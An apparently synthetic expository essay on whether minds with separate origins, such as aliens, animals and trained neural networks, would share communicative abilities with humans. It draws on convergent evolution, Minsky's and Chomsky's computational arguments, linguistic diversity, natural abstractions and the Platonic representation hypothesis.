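# Whether Independently Developed Minds Can Share Communicative Abilities with Humans

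## What it would mean for separate minds to share communicative abilities

Human beings learn signals from one another, use them to refer to things, combine them into new messages and work out what a speaker intends. Linguists, biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have asked whether a mind with a separate origin would develop the same abilities. Some want to write messages for other planets. Universe Today's *Language in the Cosmos I* describes a Los Angeles symposium on that problem, organised by METI International, which promotes messaging to extraterrestrial intelligence. Others study whales or songbirds, or train artificial agents on a joint task and examine the signals the agents develop.

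The question has no single answer, partly because a "communicative ability" is any capacity that communication draws on, and a mind could have one such capacity without the others. The word "share" is more ambiguous. It can mean that another mind does the same sort of thing as we do, that its messages have a similar structure to ours, or that we could talk to it. Individual specialists have also changed their minds. The linguist Noam Chomsky, for example, once expected that humans would be unable to learn alien languages, but later came to expect those languages to resemble ours.

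### Signals, codes, reference and compositionality

*Why language really is not a communication system* quotes the biologist John Maynard Smith's definition of a signal as an act or structure that alters the behaviour of other organisms and that evolved because of that effect. A bird's alarm call is a signal by this definition, but the rustle of a fleeing deer is not, although a wolf may act on it, because the rustle did not evolve for its effect on wolves. Applying the definition to machines requires replacing "evolved" with "arose through learning or training".

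A code is a particular pairing of signals with meanings. English and French are different codes, and a child can learn either with the same abilities. Much research on animals relies on what *Overcoming bias in the comparison of human language and animal communication* calls the code model, in which a signaller encodes a message, the message crosses a channel where noise may distort it, and a receiver decodes it, ideally without loss. The model grew out of Claude Shannon's information theory, and the paper argues that it narrows how researchers think about animals. It is also a narrow picture of human communication, since a guest who decodes every word of "it's cold in here" may still have to work out that the speaker wants the window shut.

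*Nonhuman and Nonhuman-Human Communication* follows Terrence Deacon's book *The Symbolic Species* in treating reference as more than association. An animal associates a colour with an outcome when it learns that a red button delivers food and a green one does not. By contrast, the word "blue" refers to the same property in any context, whether it describes a pansy, a berry, a band of wavelengths or the skin of a fictional character.

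A message is compositional if its meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and on how the speaker combines them. *Overlooked evidence for semantic compositionality and signal reduction in wild chimpanzees* uses a standard example, "John broke the glass", in which the word order shows that John acts and the glass is acted on. Swapping "John" and "the glass" would change the meaning, even though the words are the same. Combining signals is a weaker requirement than compositionality. *Utterance evolution* defines a combination as two or more meaningful signals joined into a longer meaningful structure, however the meaning of the whole relates to the meanings of the parts.

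### Three different claims

Someone who expects aliens or machines to "have language like ours" may mean only that they would have the same kind of ability, such as combining signals. A stronger claim is that their codes would have a similar structure, such as classes of words like nouns and verbs. The strongest is that they and we could each work out what the other means well enough to act on it in new situations.

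Minds with the same communicative ability can use codes with different structures, as human sign languages show. Signers can build sentences as well as speakers can, but they can use two hands and the face to express several parts of a message at once, whereas a speaker has one voice and must say one word after another. The linguists Jeffrey Punske and Bridget Samuels drew on this contrast at the METI symposium. According to Universe Today, they suspect that alien languages would combine discrete meaningful units into larger ones, but they think human vocal anatomy may explain some of the linear order in our own languages. They also pointed out that some linguists doubt whether nouns and verbs are universal even among humans.

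Similar structure does not guarantee understanding either. Turkish and Japanese both put the verb at the end of the sentence and add strings of suffixes to it, but a person who knows only one of them cannot follow the other. In the Quanta Magazine interview *Why Extraterrestrial Life May Not Seem Entirely Alien*, the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum says that dolphin whistles and wolf howls look almost identical except in scale when plotted as spectrograms, which show how pitch changes over time. A whistle he slowed down sounded rather like a howl. He attributes the similarity to both animals calling over long distances through surroundings that distort and absorb sound, where a varying pitch preserves the information. That is a good explanation of the similarity, but it does not enable a wolf to work out what a dolphin's whistle is about.

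In *The Universe of Minds*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2014) proposes a test of understanding that does not depend on codes. Two minds pass if the same inputs lead them to similar outputs, as when both continue a number sequence in the same way. The test seems too strict, because two chess players can follow each other's remarks perfectly and still prefer different moves. It also seems too lax, because two thermostats respond alike and understand nothing. Yampolskiy adds that minds able to predict each other perfectly would be identical, but conversation requires far less than that. More usefully, he observes that two minds may find it hard to communicate without a common protocol, culture or environment, which they would need in addition to whatever abilities they share.

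### Where similarity comes from

Two creatures can resemble each other because they inherited a trait from the same ancestor, as all modern birds inherited feathers. They can also resemble each other because one copied the other, as a parrot does when it learns "hello" from people. The remaining possibility is convergence, in which two lineages or systems arrive at a similar trait separately. Kershenbaum's example is the wing. The last common ancestor of birds and bats was a small lizard-like animal that lived over 300 million years ago and had no wings, so the two groups must have evolved theirs separately, as pterosaurs and insects also did.

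Only convergence, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently, provides much evidence about minds that nobody has met. An ability that two species inherited from a common ancestor arose once, and a single occurrence does not show how often it would arise elsewhere. A parrot that says "hello" learned the word from people, so the word is evidence only about the parrot's surroundings. Its capacity to copy sounds, which biologists call vocal learning, did not come from people. When two lineages reach the same result from different starting points, it is reasonable to look for a cause that is not specific to either and might also operate on a third.

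The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould is a well-known opponent of this reasoning. He argued that if the "tape of life" were rewound and replayed, evolution would take a radically different path. In *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, the philosophers Powell and Mariscal (2015) read Gould's thesis as a claim about frequency. In their terms, an outcome is radically contingent if it depends on events that would not recur in the vast majority of alternative histories. We can observe only one history of life, so we cannot measure this frequency directly. Convergence partly makes up for this, because separate lineages within that history can serve as natural experiments. But using convergence to predict what would happen elsewhere requires strong assumptions: that the problem a trait solves is common, that it has few good solutions, and that lineages can reach those solutions from very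 different starting points.

### The eyes of octopuses and vertebrates

The textbook example of convergence meets these conditions fairly well. Octopuses, squid and vertebrates all have camera eyes, in which a lens projects an image onto a retina. Gavriouchkina, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system* that the last common ancestor of these animals had no image-forming eye. The usual explanation for the similarity is optics. Eyes have evolved more than forty times on Earth and come in many designs, but according to Universe Today, only one design works well for a large animal that needs sharp vision. Since the laws of optics hold everywhere, large animals on other planets that need sharp vision should have similar eyes.

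Optics fixed the general plan of the eye in vertebrates and cephalopods (the group that includes squid and octopuses) but not the details, which differ more than popular accounts suggest. In a vertebrate eye, light passes through several layers of cells before it reaches the photoreceptors, and the retina does a good deal of processing before it sends the signal to the brain. In a squid or octopus, light strikes the photoreceptors directly, and their fibres run straight to large optic lobes, which process the signal. A diagram in *The Evolution of Complex Organs* shows that the optic nerve does not cut through the retina in these animals, so they have no blind spot. The lenses also differ in material. In the bobtail squid, Gavriouchkina and colleagues found two classes of lens protein, one unique to cephalopods and the other to a wider group of invertebrates.

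More than 60% of the gene transcripts active in the octopus eye have counterparts active in vertebrate eyes, according to earlier work cited by Gavriouchkina and colleagues. Their comparison of cell types suggests that the common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates may already have had two kinds of photoreceptor and two populations of nerve cells in a simpler eye. So the camera eye evolved separately in the two lineages, but some of its components were probably inherited. Anyone who claims that two species converged on an ability to communicate likewise has to specify whether they mean the whole ability or some of its components.

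Minds are harder to compare than eyes. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, object that psychologists who report convergent cognition start from a list of human capacities and then look for them in other species. They note that researchers have called crows "feathered apes", but nobody asks whether apes are wingless crows. They also argue that cognition cannot be separated from the senses and limbs through which an animal deals with its world, and bodies differ enormously. The objection is strong against a label as loose as "intelligence", but weaker against a narrow description such as "acquires its calls by imitating others", which an observer can check without first deciding how human the animal is. Powell and Mariscal similarly argue that convergence on a specific trait, such as blubber, is better evidence against Gould than convergence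 on a general one, such as insulation, and "communicates" is a general trait.

### Degrees of independence

Independence is the degree to which a mind got an ability without inheriting or copying it from the mind we compare it with. It is never quite total among living things on Earth because, as *Addressing convergence in the emerging era of structural phylogenetics* points out, it is widely accepted that they are all related. Biologists disagree about how much independence convergence requires. Under the standard definition, a trait shared by two lineages is convergent if they did not inherit it in an unbroken line from their common ancestor. A stricter minority also rules out cases where the lineages inherited the genetic and developmental machinery that produces the trait.

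A few convergences between distant groups are stronger evidence than dozens among close relatives. On separate Caribbean islands, *Anolis* lizards have repeatedly evolved the same set of body forms, each suited to a particular microhabitat. Some authors have treated this as evidence against Gould, but Powell and Mariscal reject it because the lizards started out with nearly the same developmental machinery and kept it after the sea separated them. The number of cases is also a poor guide. Insects and spiders have evolved to mimic ants more than 70 times, but this doesn't show what would evolve on a planet without ants. Distance is itself only a rough measure, since very old genes can underlie similar traits in very different animals, and the distances are uncertain. *Time in mind* dates the split between cephalopods and vertebrates to over 550 million years ago, while Kershenbaum puts the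 common ancestor of humans and octopuses at around 800 million. Birds and mammals split much later, about 320 million years ago.

*Evolution of Brains and Computers* proposes studying synthetic minds as an alternative to comparing species. Artificial systems have no biological ancestors, but they may still not be independent of human minds, because humans design them and some learn from human data, which is a form of copying. A shared environment does not make two minds less independent, but it limits what we can conclude from their similarity, because minds that converged under the same conditions might not have done so under others. "Environment" should include social surroundings as well as physical ones. Marino (2008), in *Beautiful Minds*, uses the word this way to explain how primates and whales, which live in such different places, could have faced similar pressures.

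The table shows what each main test case has in common with adult human speakers. "Training data" means the examples of communication a mind learns from.

| Case | Ancestry | Environment | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraterrestrials (hypothetical) | None, if their life began separately | The laws of physics; perhaps little else | None |
| Songbirds | A common ancestor about 320 million years ago | Air and land; often the same habitats | None in the wild; they hear their own species |
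| Whales | A common mammalian ancestor, more recent than the one shared with birds | Same planet, but life in water; social groups | None in the wild |
| Bonobos | A very recent common ancestor; with chimpanzees, our closest living relatives | Land, objects that hands can grasp, social groups | None in the wild; people have taught symbols to some captive animals |
| Deaf children without a sign language | Fully human | Human homes and families | No language they can perceive, though they see the gestures of hearing people |
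| Agents trained from scratch | No biological descent; people design the networks | Usually a simulated task that people have built | No human language; sometimes human-made images |
| Language models (neural networks trained to predict text) | No biological descent; people design the networks | Little direct contact with the physical world | Vast amounts of human writing |

Only the hypothetical case is independent of humans in every column. The deaf children differ from adult speakers mainly in the last column, so they are a good test of what people can do without a language to learn from, but they tell us little about what non-human minds would do. With agents trained from scratch, it is hard to distinguish what the agents developed themselves from what their designers built in.

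### Four proposed causes

If something constrains communication the way optics constrains eyes, there are four main candidates. The first is limits on computation. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, and Chomsky in his later work hold that any mind short of time and memory would be driven to the same few efficient methods. The second is a shared environment, since minds that deal with the same kinds of objects and events may form similar concepts and so have similar things to talk about. The third is social need, on the argument that creatures that benefit from coordinating will settle on signals to do so. The fourth is transmission through learning, in which each generation learns a code from the one before, so features that are hard to learn tend to drop out.

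Of these causes, limits on computation would constrain solitary and social minds equally, but social need does not affect a creature that gains nothing from others, however intelligent it is.

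## Limits that every problem-solver faces

Any animal or machine that solves problems has limited time, memory and materials. Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, argued that these limits would lead alien minds to think in ways like ours, and that we could therefore converse with them. He described his own arguments as "very weak" and asked readers to pretend that matters were clearer than they are. Chomsky later based part of his own case on these arguments.

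Minsky used "intelligence" for the ability to solve hard problems quickly, such as those involved in building a spaceship. Birds fly well, but they inherit the ability rather than working it out. He estimated that evolution took a trillion bird-years to arrive at flight, while people took only some hundreds of person-years. His argument therefore covers aliens that can learn to solve new kinds of problems, but not creatures that inherit all their skills.

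### Economics and sparseness

Minsky's first principle, which he called economics, is that every intelligence must develop symbols for objects, causes and goals. He argued that a scene with 50 features contains about a quadrillion subsets of features, so a creature that stored every scene whole would never see the same one twice and could learn nothing from experience. Dividing scenes into objects lets a creature recognise a familiar object in new surroundings and use what it learned before. Goals save time by letting the creature break a hard problem into easier ones and check whether it is making progress.

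Minsky argued that aliens who took in a whole scene at once, without dividing it into things, would face limits too. A memory that works like a hologram is good at detecting a copy of one picture inside another, but very bad at detecting two parts of a picture that stand in a particular relation, because it gives no separate access to the parts. He admitted that he could not prove that every problem-solver must use goals and subgoals. He knew of no other method as powerful, but that is weak evidence about what might evolve elsewhere.

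Minsky's second principle, sparseness, is that some ideas are so much simpler than any alternative with the same use that every evolving intelligence will come across them. Arithmetic is the only example he works out. If we try to build a number system that skips 4, we have to decide what 2 plus 2 is. If we choose 5, then 5, 7 and 9 become even, and once we have fixed everything else, we have only renamed the old numbers. If we instead make two numbers equal, say 139 and 145, then 6 must equal 0, and 4 plus 5 must equal 3. Minsky dismissed such systems as useless for keeping track of real things, but we use one whenever we add five hours to ten o'clock and get three. This exception barely weakens his argument, because people who read clocks also count in the ordinary way.

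### The smallest computer programs

Minsky once set out to run every possible computer program, beginning with the smallest. He used Turing machines, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936 as a model of step-by-step calculation. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each combination of the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, a rule determines which symbol the head writes, which way the head moves and which state comes next. With enough tape and time, this simple model can calculate anything that a modern computer can.

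Since a Turing machine is fully described by its rules, one can list all the machines in order of size and run them one by one. In one standard format with two symbols, there are 64 machines with one state, 20,736 with two states and almost 17 million with three. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow examined the first few thousand. Some stopped, many erased whatever was on the tape, and most fell into a loop. The few that did something interesting all repeatedly made a string of symbols longer by one. Two rules are enough to do this: if the cell holds a 1, move right; if the cell is blank, write a 1 and move right.

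Minsky called these counting devices A-machines. He thought some were bound to appear in any growing mind, long before a "B-machine", a device that counts in a truly different way. The experiment is suggestive, but he tells it as an anecdote, without a table of results, and he himself judged which behaviour was interesting. Adding one mark after another is also much simpler than multiplication.

Minsky argued that simple ideas should be isolated like islands, because there are few short sets of rules and so few things they can produce. In binary, for instance, there are fewer than 2,048 programs of ten digits or less but 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of a thousand digits, so hardly any of those strings has a short program. Minsky expected that if we slightly changed a string that does have one, no similarly short set of rules would produce the result.

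This reasoning proves less than he wanted. A string of a thousand zeros has a very short program, and a string of zeros with a single 1 in the three-hundredth place needs only a slightly longer one to add the exception. Arithmetic is protected from small changes because its parts depend on one another, so an exception in one place causes contradictions everywhere else. Most ideas lack this protection. Aliens could have a concept of ownership much like ours with a few exceptions added, and those exceptions would cause no contradictions.

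### From objects and causes to nouns and clauses

Minsky then turned from thought to grammar and guessed that our brains have special machinery for representing objects, differences and causes. Symbols for objects often correspond to nouns. Symbols for differences, which include both changes in one object and contrasts between two, correspond to verbs. When we notice a difference, we look for its cause and represent that cause in the same way as an object. His evidence is that English speakers say "It soon will start to rain", which has a subject even though nobody performs the action. This is a poor example, because Italian speakers just say *piove* ("rains"), with no stated subject.

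Minsky's case for clauses is better. We can treat any description as a single component of another, as when "the dog barked" becomes part of "Anna thinks the dog barked". This lets a mind reuse the same machinery on ever larger structures, which helps when it has a limited number of parts. Minsky held that aliens who could not embed descriptions in this way could not think about their own thoughts, and so would lack general intelligence however skilled they were in other ways. No comparable need forces a mind to sort its signals into nouns and verbs.

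He also limited his claim to aliens who want to cooperate. The pressure for efficiency may apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when creatures still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world. Beings far beyond that stage might have concerns we could not understand, though he hoped we might still share their ways of keeping account of space and time. Sparseness must also fail at some point, because complicated ideas have many variants. We cannot find that point by introspection, since standing on two feet feels simple but takes very complex brain machinery. Beyond arithmetic, his candidates for shared ideas included utility and simple program-like procedures, which he thought might be enough to arrange trade. He also expected sparseness to support Lincos, a language for interstellar messages that starts from elementary mathematics.

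### Chomsky's two positions

Chomsky had given nearly the opposite answer two years before Minsky's essay appeared. *Things No Amount of Learning Can Teach* (Chomsky and Gliedman, 1983), an interview in *Omni* magazine, discusses the sentence "John believes he is intelligent", in which "he" can be John or someone else, but in "John believes him to be intelligent", "him" cannot be John. English speakers know this from an early age without being taught it. Chomsky concluded that children are born with universal grammar, his term for the principles that all human languages necessarily share and that are part of human biology.

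John Gliedman asked Chomsky in an interview whether we could learn the language of intelligent aliens. Chomsky replied that we could not if it violated universal grammar, and he thought it highly likely that it would, since a language can be organised in many ways. (The transcript on his website has "highly unlikely", but Universe Today quotes "highly likely", and only the latter fits Gliedman's next remark, that perhaps the grammar should not be called universal.) Such a language could work perfectly well for its speakers, but humans would have to study it as scientists study physics, with generations of labour for each significant advance.

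This pessimism depended on universal grammar being an accident of our evolution. Chomsky had written in 1975 that its necessity was biological, not logical, and as late as 2000 he wrote that "Martian could be different". According to Universe Today, a 2002 review that he wrote with Marc Hauser and Tecumseh Fitch separated the systems for producing signals and handling concepts from a small core of recursion, which applies rules repeatedly to their own results. A smaller core makes it easier to believe that something similar could arise elsewhere.

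Watumull and Chomsky (2020) drew that conclusion in *Rethinking universality*. They argue that the core of human language is close to the best possible solution to a computational problem, and that its properties follow from laws that hold for any computing system. In their view, a Martian language might not be so different from human language.

### Merge and a three-word phrase

The core operation in this theory is Merge, which takes two items and forms a set containing them, without changing either. In symbols, Merge(X, Y) = {X, Y}. The result can itself go into a further Merge. The phrase "old car dealer" shows why this matters, because there are two ways to build it:

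- Merge(car, dealer) = {car, dealer}, and then Merge(old, {car, dealer}) = {old, {car, dealer}}. This is a car dealer who is old.
- Merge(old, car) = {old, car}, and then Merge({old, car}, dealer) = {{old, car}, dealer}. This is a dealer in old cars.

The words and their order are the same in both cases, so the difference in meaning comes from the grouping. A set has no order, so {old, car} and {car, old} are the same object. Watumull and Chomsky infer that word order is not part of the core and comes only from the demands of speech. They point out that grammatical rules in every language depend on grouping rather than on counting words. To turn "The man who is tired is leaving" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is", which belongs to the main clause, rather than the first.

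Merge can also take an item from inside a structure and join it to the whole. Linguists use this to explain why "what" comes first in "What did you buy?" even though we understand it as the thing bought.

Watumull and Chomsky connect this to Minsky's experiment by arguing that counting is a form of Merge. If a language had only one word, repeated Merge would produce a series of larger and larger objects, which could stand for one, two, three and so on. The smallest interesting Turing machines all count, so Watumull and Chomsky think it "not implausible" that evolution would soon arrive at something like Merge. But this makes counting a special case of Merge, with one word instead of thousands, and a search that finds the special case has not necessarily found the general operation. None of the machines in Minsky's account combined different items into a phrase.

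### Simple on which machine?

Both arguments require simplicity to be a fact about the universe, not about our notation. Watumull and Chomsky measure a program's complexity by its length in bits when compressed as much as possible, but that length depends on the programming language. Sorting a list takes one word in a language with a built-in command for it and a page in a language without one.

Mathematicians have a partial answer. If A and B are two universal machines, meaning machines that can each imitate any other, and K is the length of the shortest program that produces an output x, then

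|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

where c depends on the two machines and not on x. It is roughly the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. For an output that needs a program of a billion bits, a difference of a few thousand bits hardly matters. But for something as small as Merge or a two-rule counting machine, c can be far larger than the whole program, and the two machines may then disagree about which of two operations is simpler. The guarantee is weakest for exactly the very small programs that Minsky and Chomsky rely on.

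Merge, which combines items into an unordered set, illustrates the difficulty. Putting one item after another to form a string seems at least as simple. A Turing machine keeps its symbols in order along a tape, so it can store a string directly but has to encode a set with brackets or something similar. A different device might handle sets more easily than strings.

Chomsky once took this problem seriously. He and Watumull recall that in 1965 he compared choosing a measure of simplicity for grammars to determining the value of a physical constant, to be settled by evidence about humans. They now argue that this special measure has become unnecessary, because in later versions of the theory a child answers a short series of questions about the language, stopping when none remain, instead of comparing whole grammars and picking the simplest. Even if that is right about children, it does not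 supply a measure that would apply to Martians.

### Which structures evolution produces

Minsky assumed that every evolutionary process tries relatively simple systems first, and Watumull and Chomsky write that a search through possible programs automatically works from the shortest to the longest. But evolution modifies existing organisms rather than trying designs in order of complexity, and the results can be awkward, like the layout of the vertebrate retina.

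There is good evidence for a weaker claim, that random mutations produce simple structures far more often than complicated ones. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, explain the idea with monkeys at keyboards. On a keyboard with M keys, a monkey has a chance of 1/M¹⁰⁰⁰ of typing a particular string of a thousand characters. If a computer treats the typing as a program, the monkey can produce the string 010101… by hitting the 21 characters of an instruction to print "01" 500 times, and the chance rises to 1/M²¹. Genes are more like the instruction than like the string, because development turns them into a body. For many systems of this kind, the probability P(p) that random genes produce a structure p obeys

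P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK(p) − b)

where K(p) is an estimate of the structure's complexity, and a and b are constants for the system. The maximum probability therefore falls exponentially as complexity rises.

Johnston and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which square tiles stick together into larger shapes. They favoured shapes made of 16 tiles and treated all 13,079,255 of them as equally fit. The 17 most symmetrical shapes are just over a millionth of the total, yet they made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the populations. Because selection did not favour symmetry, this bias must come from which shapes mutations tend to produce. Nature shows a similar pattern. Protein complexes with six subunits are much more symmetrical than the full range of possible ones. RNA molecules 30 bases long can fold into about three million shapes, but a database of natural RNA contains only 17,603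 of them, and the simple ones are the most common.

This helps Minsky and Chomsky somewhat, but a result about proteins may not hold for brains. Johnston and colleagues say that the bias may be weak for complex traits that depend on many genes, which presumably include language. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (2024) extends the finding to biomorphs, the computer-drawn figures that Richard Dawkins devised as a simple model of bodily development, but notes that clear evidence from real development will be harder to obtain. Complexity in these studies also depends on the system that builds the structure. For proteins, it is the number of different kinds of binding surface that the complex needs. Applying the result to Merge would require knowing how many genetic changes a brain needs to perform it, which nobody knows.

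Watumull and Chomsky's own account, in which only humans have Merge, raises a further difficulty. If Merge were as easy to reach as eyes, which evolved many times, other large-brained species should have reached it too. Merge may be useless without a large stock of concepts and a memory that can hold half-built structures, which would explain why they lack it. But then we can infer little from Merge's simplicity about where it will appear, and we should ask how common the prerequisites are. Minsky was more hopeful, reasoning that we probably developed a large intelligence in some likely way because we were the first on Earth to do so, but a single case cannot support that conclusion.

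### The cost of exceptions

A newer argument from limited resources avoids some of these problems because it concerns which ways of thinking last, regardless of the order in which they arise. In *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, Dittrich and Kinne (2025) try to explain why brains and artificial neural networks form similar representations, the internal patterns that stand for an input. They propose that a learner in a changing world faces an "exception tax" if it relies on clues that work only in some places.

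Suppose an animal has to tell edible berries from poisonous ones. Edible berries are always round. They are also red in one valley, but in the next valley the red ones are poisonous, and the animal cannot tell which valley it is in. If it spends equal time in both, guessing by colour is no better than chance, and correcting the guesses takes one bit of information per berry, or a million bits for a million berries. An animal that uses shape needs information only to learn the rule. In standard cases this amount grows with the logarithm of the number of berries, so it only doubles between a thousand berries and a million. The first animal could learn a separate rule for each valley, but those rules take more memory with each added valley. Beyond some number of valleys, using the stable clue always requires fewer bits in total.

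The objection about notation applies less to this argument, because a fixed difference between two machines cannot cancel a penalty that keeps growing. Its conclusion is also more modest. Dittrich and Kinne warn that a stable clue need not be a cause. A hidden factor may produce both the clue and the outcome, or the clue may be a quirk of the instrument that recorded it. They expect minds to represent causes only where causes are fairly separate and can change one at a time. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation, that brains and networks resemble each other because both deal with similar images and tasks. To distinguish the two explanations, they suggest varying the kinds of change a network encounters while keeping its data and design fixed. If they are right, minds anywhere would tend to represent whatever stays the same, which gives some support to Minsky's economics principle, though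 the argument has no bearing on grammar.

### How much human languages share

If universal grammar reflects laws of computation, at least human languages should obey it. In *The myth of language universals*, Evans and Levinson (2009) argue that these languages share little structure. Spoken languages have between 11 and 144 distinctive sounds, and sign languages have none. Chinese and Malay do not mark tense. Riau Indonesian has neither a fixed word order nor case endings to show who did what to whom. In some languages, the words of a phrase can be separated, so "This woman caught that huge butterfly" can come out as something like "That this huge caught woman butterfly", with markings to show which words belong to which noun. Evans and Levinson conclude that many languages show no recursion in their syntax. They add that today's 7,000 or so languages are probably less than 2% of all those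 that people have ever spoken, and that linguists have described fewer than a tenth of today's languages well.

Generative linguists, who work in Chomsky's tradition, reply that the diversity is on the surface. Watumull and Chomsky's favourite example is Warlpiri, an Australian language with very free word order. Kenneth Hale and Julie Anne Legate studied it more closely and found the usual hierarchical structure. In the 1983 interview, Chomsky compared the differences between languages to choices from a menu. English puts the main word of a phrase first ("to John") and Japanese puts it last ("John to"), and one such choice has effects throughout the language. Generative linguists also say that universal grammar is what a child brings to learning a language, not a list of features that every language must display. A child whose parents speak a language without embedded clauses can still learn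 English.

Evans and Levinson are unpersuaded. They say that experts either cannot state the hidden common structure clearly or do not agree that it exists, and that the menu theory has made false predictions about how children learn and how languages change. They also argue that some claims about universal grammar are unfalsifiable.

Much of this dispute is about codes, whereas the claim about Merge is about an ability. Any healthy child can learn any human language, so all humans could have Merge even if their languages differ as much as Evans and Levinson think. Their evidence counts more against the expectation that alien languages will look like ours, since a single species has produced such variety. If they are wrong and all human languages share a deep structure, common inheritance would explain it as well as the laws of computation would. Yet their own view supports convergence better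 in one way. They explain the patterns that recur across languages as stable engineering solutions to several constraints at once, and languages that reached the same solution separately would be better evidence about other minds than a blueprint in human genes.

### Different senses, different mathematics

The philosopher Gonzalo Munévar, who spoke at the same Los Angeles symposium as Watumull, raised another challenge. According to Universe Today, he thinks creatures with different senses and cognitive structures would not develop similar scientific theories, or even similar mathematics. This is plausible for science. A species that sensed electric fields and had no eyes might understand charge long before it studied light, and its theories might group phenomena in ways we would find hard to follow.

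Arithmetic is less vulnerable, because a counting machine works the same way whatever it counts. Watumull and Chomsky reject a similar suggestion by the physicist Mark Alford, mainly by comparing it to the old belief that languages can differ without limit, but the failure of that belief is not evidence about numbers. Minsky's argument is a better answer, though it shows only that counting is easy to come by. A mind may contain some counting machinery and never develop a theory of numbers or words for them. Evans and Levinson cite reports of a human language without numerals, whose speakers have the same kind of brain as everyone else. Two species that both developed arithmetic would probably agree about it, but we cannot assume that every intelligent species would develop it.

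### What we would share with such minds

If Minsky and Chomsky were right, we would share some concepts with intelligent aliens, certainly number and probably object, cause and goal. Both species could also build an unlimited range of thoughts by placing one inside another. According to Universe Today, Watumull is confident that an alien language would have nouns, verbs and clauses. Merge does not guarantee nouns or verbs, because it joins items of any kind. His confidence in those must therefore depend on Minsky's less secure inference from objects and differences to classes of words.

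We would not share a vocabulary, since no law of computation connects the sound "water" with water. We might not share a channel either. Mental Floss' *Linguists Say We Might Be Able to Communicate With Aliens* reports that Chomsky, Watumull and the linguist Ian Roberts expected grammar to be a smaller barrier than the aliens' "externalization system", their means of turning thoughts into signals. Punske and Samuels were a little more hopeful. The Space.com columnist Leonard David quotes their prediction that the laws of physics may make some aspects of externalisation similar too.

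Limits on computation give a mind no reason to send signals. Watumull and Chomsky think that Merge first served thought, and that people began using it to communicate only later. A solitary creature could have Merge and never communicate with anyone. If it did want to talk to us, it would need to have noticed some of the same things in the world that we have.

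## A shared environment and shared concepts

Two minds can talk about rivers only if each has some way of telling rivers from everything else. One reason to expect this of minds with separate origins is that both have to predict what happens around them. A mind can't track every drop of water in a valley, so it must group things that behave alike and ignore most of the detail. If some groupings are much more useful for prediction than others, minds that learn to predict the world should end up with many of the same ones. Minsky expected any mind with limited resources to have general ideas of object and cause. The argument from prediction extends to particular kinds of object, such as rivers and trees, but it applies only to minds that deal with similar surroundings.

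### Natural abstractions

In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, the AI safety researcher Wentworth (2021) starts from the fact that most details of a system have no effect far away from it. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but we can predict how hard it pushes on a piston from its temperature, its volume and the amount of gas, knowing almost nothing about any single molecule. Wentworth hypothesises that most of the physical world is like this, that the short summaries that matter at a distance are the concepts people ordinarily use, and that a wide range of minds would learn roughly the same concepts.

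In his slides, Wentworth also presents the idea as a foundation for language, with trees, pencils and apples as examples. In the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he argues from the fact that people learn words from very few examples. If a child knew a million objects and "tree" could mean any set of them, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible meanings, and after hearing ten objects called trees, the child would still not know whether an eleventh was one. If only 100,000 of those sets were serious candidates, the child could identify the right one with about 17 well-chosen yes-or-no questions. Wentworth infers that natural abstractions are separate from one another, with no gradual series between them. On his view, people on an equatorial island may have no concept of snow, but if two people both have one, their concepts will not differ only slightly.

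Fast word learning shows that human learners consider few meanings for a new word, but not that the world narrows the choice, because children also share a type of brain with the adults who teach them. If the brain narrows the choice, fast word learning is evidence about only one lineage.

Several commenters objected that people in the same surroundings form different concepts. One gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who sail between two islands by imagining a third and tracking its position against the stars. Western anthropologists took this third island for an emergency refuge, although it sometimes does not exist. The navigators, in turn, found it hard to see what a map drawn from above represents, though both groups could cross the same sea. Another commenter distinguished the "useful abstraction hypothesis", that short summaries work well, from the "unique abstraction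 hypothesis", that only one set of them does. The navigators are a good counterexample to the second, although the anthropologists did eventually work out what the third island was for.

Wentworth's best reply is that information relevant in many places is likely to matter to almost any goal. This is convincing for temperature, fairly convincing for trees, and much less convincing for justice, which one commenter thought would depend on human social instincts and their particular evolutionary history. Goals also matter more when even the best summary is too long for a mind to hold, because what the mind can leave out then depends on what it wants. The later review *Natural Abstractions* formally proves several of Wentworth's theoretical results, but criticises the research's progress and methods.

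### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Experiments on neural networks led to a similar idea. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things on a wall. Photographs and sentences are like shadows cast by the same world, so a network that learns only from photographs and one that learns only from text should develop more similar representations as each improves. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the work began in early 2023, when researchers could see that larger networks did better at many tasks but did not know why.

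Huh and colleagues suggest that each new task rules out some ways of representing the world, so fewer representations can serve a hundred tasks than ten. Larger networks should also be more likely to arrive at similar representations, because they can express more of them and so are more likely to reach the best one. Two small networks may end up with different compromises.

They also give a mathematical argument about how often events occur together. The pointwise mutual information of two events a and b is

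PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

where P is probability. Suppose rain appears in 10% of scenes, umbrellas in 5%, and both in 4%. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in only 0.5% of scenes, so the ratio is 8 and the PMI is 3. Counting in photographs would give the same answer as counting in written descriptions, provided that every photograph and every description recorded all the events. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the argument depends on this assumption. Real senses do not satisfy it, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

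*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that networks have similar structure but objects to the Platonic reading. It argues that representations cannot converge on a pattern of probabilities, because such a pattern is not itself a representation. This objection seems partly a matter of wording, since two networks could still converge on the same way of representing those probabilities.

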